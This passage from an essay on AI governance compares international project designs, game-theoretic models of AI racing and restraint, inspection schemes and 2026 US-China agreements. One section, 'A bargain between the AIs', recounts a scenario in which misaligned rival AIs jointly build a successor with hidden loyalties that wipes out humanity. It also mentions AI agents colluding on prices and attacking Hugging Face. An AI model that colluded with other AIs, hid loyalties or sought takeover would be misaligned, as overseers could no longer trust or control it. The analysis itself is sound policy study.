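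Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a more commercial precedent. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran a global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War. It negotiated with a small group of allies and reached an interim agreement within two years of passing the law that authorised the project. The satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

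The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the rules ensured that it could never have less than 50.5%. Important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block those decisions forever. The other members accepted American control at first in return for a promise of new negotiations. The final agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%.

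Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed proposal, called Intelsat for AGI, on this history. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chip production. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to take part.

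The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that obeyed its limits on training, whether or not they joined, and sell the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders.

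The requirement for the founders' agreement may be more important than it looks. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 67.5% of the vote, which is more than two thirds. The United States would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

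The proposal is also designed to stop the United States from taking the AI. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Each founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. But the weights normally have to be unlocked on the computers that run the AI, and half of the project's computers would be in the United States. American soldiers might be able to seize a running system and disable the switches. Forethought's earlier report leaves open whether anybody could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

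The plans differ most in how they treat members and outsiders:

| | MAGIC | A laboratory like CERN | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who joins** | Any state that accepts the treaty | States | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies |
| **Who votes** | Not specified | Each state has one vote at CERN | Countries, in proportion to their shares |
| **Who holds the AI** | One secure facility, or a few linked ones | The laboratory | The founders together, with half the computers in the United States |
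| **What stops outsiders** | Limits on training and exports of chips | At CERN, only the cost of competing | Limits on training, and loss of AI trade for countries that break them |

Intelsat for AGI has the clearest rules, but it would probably start as one more competitor. To get well ahead of outsiders, it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner, and accepts this in exchange for more freedom to slow down later. MAGIC would slow development at once, but only if the strongest countries had already agreed to it.

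China is the hardest problem for Intelsat for AGI. The original Intelsat managed without the Soviet Union, which was behind in satellite communications, had little need for an international system and set up only a small rival. China would be a much stronger outsider and would have more to fear from being left out. Forethought would offer countries that obeyed the limits a share of the profits, access to some of the AI, and a promise not to use it against their sovereignty. Such promises matter because, as another Forethought note, *AGI and World Government*, explains, a large enough jump in AI capability could turn the first project to build AGI into a world government without anyone having planned it. But the same jump would give the project the power to break its promises, so China might want its own AI as insurance.

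Forethought tentatively prefers an international project of this kind to a purely American one, because the other members would be a check on any would-be dictator. It sees concentration of power as the main danger in both. The check would be strongest while the other members could still withhold something the United States needed. The Netherlands and Japan have that leverage now because they supply equipment and materials for making advanced chips, but they might lose it once the project had all the chips it needed.

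### A bargain between the AIs

AIs might also combine after their developers had failed to. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese AIs design a new AI together, supposedly to enforce a peace treaty between the two governments. But both original AIs are misaligned, and the new one, which serves a compromise between their aims, later wipes out humanity.

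The AIs' reason for making a deal doesn't depend on the rest of the scenario. Suppose one AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything the two sides want. If there are 100 units to divide, the stronger AI can expect 48 from fighting and the weaker one 32. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger AI between 48 and 68 is better for both.

An ordinary treaty might not last. If the stronger AI expected its chance of winning to rise to 80% the following year, it could expect 64 from a war then and demand better terms, so the weaker one might prefer to fight at once. A jointly designed AI that controlled all the weapons could hold both sides to the original division. But each side would have to be sure the other had not built in a secret loyalty. AIs might be better than people at checking for such loyalties, or only better at hiding them.

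There is little evidence about how AIs from rival developers would bargain over merging. The language models that kept prices high in experiments and the agents that attacked Hugging Face show that AIs can cooperate in ways that harm other people without being told to. But nearly all of those agents came from one developer and had similar goals. AIs with different goals might find it much harder to trust each other.

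People would get a share if at least one of the AIs bargained faithfully for them. In the example, even the weaker AI could secure at least 32 units for the people it served. If neither AI bargained faithfully for people, the AIs would avoid a war, but people would get only what they could still negotiate for themselves.

A bargain reached this late could not undo the race before it. But if countries expected a bargain, they might race less intensely, because a country that came a close second could still expect a large share. To expect that, its government would have to believe that its AI was really working for it, and a government that had skipped safety tests to keep up would have little reason to believe that.

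## Can rivals hold back without merging?

Companies and governments could agree to slow down while each keeps its own AI, and they could do this long before their AIs are able to bargain for them. Skeptics usually object that everyone would cheat. The incentive to cheat depends on how dangerous it is to race, how much a lead is worth, and how soon the other side would notice. In September 2026, shortly after Amodei called for pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh combined these three factors in a model of when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

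### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far. The safety level, which represents such things as the state of alignment research and how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed g that is below 1 and that neither firm can change. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capability is above the safety level. It can then happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

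A firm's profit grows exponentially with its own capability, at rate α, and shrinks exponentially with its rival's, at rate β. If α is 2 and β is 1, one unit of progress by a firm multiplies its own profit by e², or about 7.4, and divides its rival's by e, or about 2.7. If both firms advance by one unit, each firm's profit grows about 2.7-fold. Because α is always larger than β, both firms gain when they advance by the same amount.

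The danger may increase as capability gets further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one figure, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth the same to the firms as under the actual, changing risk. A rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, and a rate of 1 means a 63% chance.

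Two cutoffs then determine what the firms do.

1. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, moving exactly as fast as safety, their profits grow at g(α − β). Pacing together therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth but spares it the hazard. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more. Either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so permanent pacing can't last.
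2. A firm that slows down alone loses more. It gives up (1 − g)α in growth, and its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit as before. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, slowing down is worth even this price to a firm in the lead, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.
3. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

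When g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows each firm's payoff, as a multiple of its starting rate of profit, if both firms start level with each other at the threshold and discount the future at a rate of 3.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

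The middle row is a trust dilemma, like the RAND game with c at 3. The top row isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms do better there by racing. The prisoner's dilemma has disappeared because the firms can watch each other and respond. In the RAND game, each country chooses once, so a country that cheats faces no response. Here, if one firm breaks away, its rival soon starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, provided the risk isn't above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers it to a permanent race. The threat of a race that never ends deters each firm from breaking away.

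But pacing has to start early. In this model, capability above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so firms that wait for safety to catch up remain exposed to the danger while their profits don't grow. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, two equally capable firms would rather race than wait once they are more than about 0.06 units above the threshold. If they raced from the threshold, they would pass that point in about an eighth of the time it takes to gain one unit.

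In the model, everyone also knows where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about that, and an optimistic one may believe its newest AI system is well below the threshold. Safety in the model also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A real pause might speed up safety work by freeing researchers to do it, or slow it by depriving them of the stronger systems they need to study.

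### Would one owner slow down?

Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse a merger, but their formulas suggest what one would do. If one owner bought both firms and had to run them at the same speed, perhaps because both use copies of the same AI, it would compare the same payoffs as before, doubled. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.87 to the owner and pacing 0.80, so it races just as the rivals did. A disaster would wipe out the owner's profits and might kill millions of other people, but the owner's calculation includes only the profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account. A law that made developers pay for the harm they risk could therefore help below the lower cutoff, where a merger wouldn't.

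A merger does help when the hazard is between the cutoffs. At a hazard of 0.9, the single owner gets 0.80 from pacing and 0.69 from racing, and it has no rival to mistrust. Two separate firms could earn the same 0.80 between them, but only if each expected the other to pace. Merging removes that mistrust, but it doesn't make the owner care about harm to other people.

A merger solves the problem of mistrust only if the two firms move together. The owner might prefer to freeze one firm and race with the other, since the frozen firm would no longer reduce the other's profits. At a constant hazard of 0.6, this is worth 0.84 to the owner, compared with 0.80 from pacing with both. Two separate firms that trusted each other could have paced at that level of risk, so in this case the merger would lead to a race that they might have avoided.

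### Secret progress

Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how advanced they are. When Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and revealing it, pacing becomes harder because a company can race unnoticed for the length of the lag. Its rival will race too once it finds out, but the company that cheated keeps its lead and earns more from it until a disaster happens.

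Permanent pacing fails below the lower cutoff whatever the lag, and above the upper cutoff it can last despite any lag. Between the two, it can last only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard, the longest workable lag is 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. If a racing firm takes a year to gain one unit of capability, those lags are about seven months and one month. An agreement can therefore tolerate the least secrecy when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

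Firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through embedded evaluators, such as METR staff working inside a company. The evaluators would have to tell the company's rivals something, because reporting only to its own board would leave the lag unchanged. Between the cutoffs, openness also doesn't guarantee a truce, because each firm may see the other racing and keep racing too.

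### Would states hold back?

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman argue that those two countries face a trust dilemma, but they start from different assumptions. Their argument requires superintelligence to be decisive enough to overcome nuclear deterrence, and states to be rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They don't defend these assumptions, which they borrow from people who want the United States to race.

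They argue that an American project could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but they think this unlikely because the data centres would be so large. Or China might think its own chances of winning were too good to risk an attack, in which case the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety.

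They illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, their table gives 2 to the state that holds back and 0 to the one that races. This must be a slip, because restraint would then be best whatever the other state did, and trust wouldn't matter. With those two payoffs swapped, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

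This is why they claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But in the RAND game with c at 3, which is also a trust dilemma, p must be above 67%. So even among trust dilemmas, the standard of inspection a treaty needs depends on how bad governments think a race would be.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the badness of a catastrophe as a variable, C, and calculates how high it must be for rivals to hold back. Each of two states either pauses or races. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state. σ is uncertainty about the technology, and the higher it is, the less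 racing improves a state's chance of winning.

Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage (W) and uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Either outcome is stable if C is | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

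In the top row, two states that consider a catastrophe five times as bad as winning is good could settle on a pause if they trusted each other. In the second row, where there is more uncertainty about the technology, they would pause even without trust.

Unequal states can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is 2, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states behave alike. The leader does better by pausing even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. More trust wouldn't help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain the leader would keep its word.

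The two papers disagree about the effect of a larger prize. Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes a race so dangerous that it supports restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger prize (W) makes restraint harder, but the model holds the damage from an out-of-control AI (C) fixed. Both could be right. If a more powerful AI would also do more damage out of control, C rises along with W, and the outcome depends on which one decision-makers believe rises faster.

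A "pause" in this model is also milder than a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still wins and gets a perfectly safe superintelligence, so the model assumes that a pause gives researchers enough time to solve the safety problem completely. Neither state would have that win to look forward to under a treaty that stopped everybody for decades.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite opinion polls, Britain's 2023 international summit, and President Biden's order that year requiring developers to share safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This evidence shows that more people were worried, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

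### Plan A

Most of these models cover only the choice between racing and restraint. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has described in much more detail how restraint might work. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. They recommend this plan but don't expect it to happen.

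They reject the idea of letting one careful developer win. They doubt that any winner would have much of a lead or would slow down voluntarily. Even if its AI were aligned, a tiny group would for some months control the world's only superintelligences and might use them to take over. Plan A is therefore close to the opposite of a single global AI. It relies on four measures:

- **Delay.** According to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, each country first declares its AI computing power, and then the whole world stops training new models while governments negotiate. Training resumes later under joint rules.
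- **Public research.** Companies publish their methods as well as their safety findings, and give outsiders access to their models.
- **Many developers.** With the research public, dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders and advance together.
- **Mutually assured compute destruction.** Each side deliberately leaves its AI computing power open to destruction by the other if the deal collapses.

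If companies have to publish their research, they can't use it to build a secret lead, and they gain less from being early. In Gan's model, the reward for being early affected the risk more than the number of labs did, so the plan could be safer than the present race even with ten times as many developers. But if any one of dozens of developers could cause a catastrophe, a common rule would have to bind even the most reckless of them.

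Plan A includes the threat of destruction because a long truce lets both sides build enormous amounts of computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's designers, argues that this growth is useful while the deal lasts, as long as the two sides prepare for its failure. Otherwise, if the deal collapsed, each would have far more chips to race with than when it signed. Plan A would have governments arrange the threat together, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threat of sabotage to arise from rivalry.

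Carrying out the threat would do more damage over time, because by the late 2030s hospitals, banks and power companies might run on the same chips. A president might order the chips destroyed to stop a rival that was weeks away from building superintelligence, but probably not over a data centre that had gone 5% above its limit. A state could therefore break the rules in small steps, none serious enough to start a war over. In some of the failures that the plan's designers describe, the monitoring works but people don't act on what it finds. For example, regulators defer to the companies, or a leader decides to expand and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

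### A ban on superintelligence

A treaty could forbid superintelligence instead of managing a slow approach to it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans in the institute's polling thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

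A ban has a clearer purpose than Plan A, and regulators wouldn't have to keep deciding how fast AI can safely advance. But superintelligence is defined by what it can do, and nobody can measure that before training the system. A workable treaty would have to limit things inspectors can check in advance, such as the size of training runs, the number of chips in one place, and perhaps some kinds of research. These limits would also prevent some useful AI, end the American lead, and impose heavy losses on investors. The power to police research could also help an authoritarian government.

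Cheating also poses different dangers under the two designs. Under a ban, a secret project has no lawful competitors, so it can take its time, and the danger grows the longer the ban lasts. Under Plan A, a secret project would have to overtake dozens of companies that were still advancing, but it could read everything they published.

Suppose a country has ten million AI chips and hides 1% of them. That is 100,000 chips, as many as xAI's Colossus, one of the world's largest AI clusters, had when it opened in 2024. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a system that needs all ten million chips today will need only the hidden 100,000 in less than seven years. Inspectors enforcing a ban would therefore have to find a larger share of the chips each year, unless the ban also stopped research into better methods, in which case they would have to monitor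 researchers too.

### What inspectors would have to check

Any agreement on development needs answers to several questions, and some are much easier to answer than others.

| Question | How inspectors could find out | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips does each country have? | Factory and sales records; chips that report their location | Chips sold or smuggled before the count began; chips with forged locations |
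| Is there a secret data centre? | Satellite pictures, electricity use, spies | Many small sites working together as one |
| What are the declared chips doing? | Devices in the data centre that record activity | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Is all the research public? | Auditors and whistleblowers inside companies | An idea that a few researchers keep to themselves |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify limits on both AI development and use in declared data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, the two sides would install simple, single-purpose devices in each data centre and build another data centre that both had inspected and trusted. This shared centre could check information from the others and report whether they had kept to the rules, without revealing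 either side's models. States could check some agreements with existing hardware, but others would need large investments first.

That timetable matters because the equipment isn't in place. If governments began building it only when they were frightened enough to sign a treaty, they would have to trust each other without it for the first few years. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the lag would be longest at the start. Governments could shorten it by building the equipment now, before agreeing on any limits.

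Inspection can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose a state's other military secrets. AI in general seems a bad candidate for arms control, since the same model may write advertisements and plan air raids. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work and think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, because it would need the very largest data centres and states could keep their military AI elsewhere. They concede that this would change if training no longer needed such large sites. It is also hard to separate a superintelligence project from other AI work at a company whose next commercial model might be the dangerous one.

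Confidence is lowest about finding secret projects. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Still, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a designer of the plan, describes a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk. If that is right, better detectors would solve the smaller problem, and the states would also need reasons to stay in the agreement year after year, even when one of them thought it could now win.

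### What governments agreed in 2026

The agreements governments and companies made in 2026 were much weaker than any of these designs. In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, which Trump calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

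On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. These measures might catch a careless training run, but they don't limit how fast a company may advance. They would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if the auditors shared what they learned with other companies or a common regulator.

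Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xi called on both countries to always keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Afterwards Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", a clear change from September. He did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

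The most specific result concerned AI already in use. Bessent said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries keep this promise, neither has to fear that the other's AI will start a war on its own, which is the danger in Critch's story of automatic retaliation. The promise may not cover the missile batteries in the first section, since firing one might not count as a major operation. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector who saw an officer approve an AI's recommendation in two seconds couldn't easily tell whether the officer had made a decision.

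None of this slows the development race. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China's government objected. The restrictions may lengthen the American lead, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, as Trump acknowledged. A future treaty would then have to count chips from Chinese factories too, and inspectors could no longer rely so heavily on the records of a few suppliers.

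The warning channel could still be useful. A government that hears about an incident from its rival is less likely to mistake an escaped AI for an attack. Shared evidence of accidents could also persuade both governments that the hazard is higher than they thought, a belief that makes restraint easier in most of these models. Trump and Xi planned to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting that year.

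### Would an enforced agreement be a singleton?

If voluntary promises are too weak, an agreement that nobody can break is a natural alternative. It might count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense if nobody could challenge it and it controlled matters as basic as taxation.

A treaty that only limited training runs would fall short of a merger. States would still set their own taxes, command their own armies and choose their own laws. Either great power could also withdraw. Under mutually assured compute destruction, a power that left would risk losing its compute, but the two governments would still each decide whether to take that risk.

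The full version of Plan A comes closer to a merger. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes how governments would limit the spread of new computing power and robots by auctioning permits for them. The proceeds would fund a dividend for citizens. In an economy that ran mostly on AI, whoever set those limits would decide how fast the economy grew and collect something very like a tax. If the United States and China could no longer leave the arrangement, it would have most of a singleton's powers.

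Smaller countries might notice little difference between a merger and an agreement that the great powers could leave. If Washington and Beijing agreed on the limits and committed to jointly destroying any unlicensed data centre, a country such as Brazil would face a single authority that it couldn't resist and might have no vote in. But that authority would last only as long as the two agreed, and it wouldn't have to rely on a single AI. The American and Chinese systems could still check each other's work, and each government could expose the other's abuses.

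The right to leave means the deal can break down, which is the risk that worries at least one of Plan A's designers most, but it also gives people a way out if the rules turn out to be wrong or the inspectors become oppressive. A treaty could expire every five years unless its members renewed it. That would stop a mistaken rule from lasting forever, but every member would also know the date by which to be ready to race.
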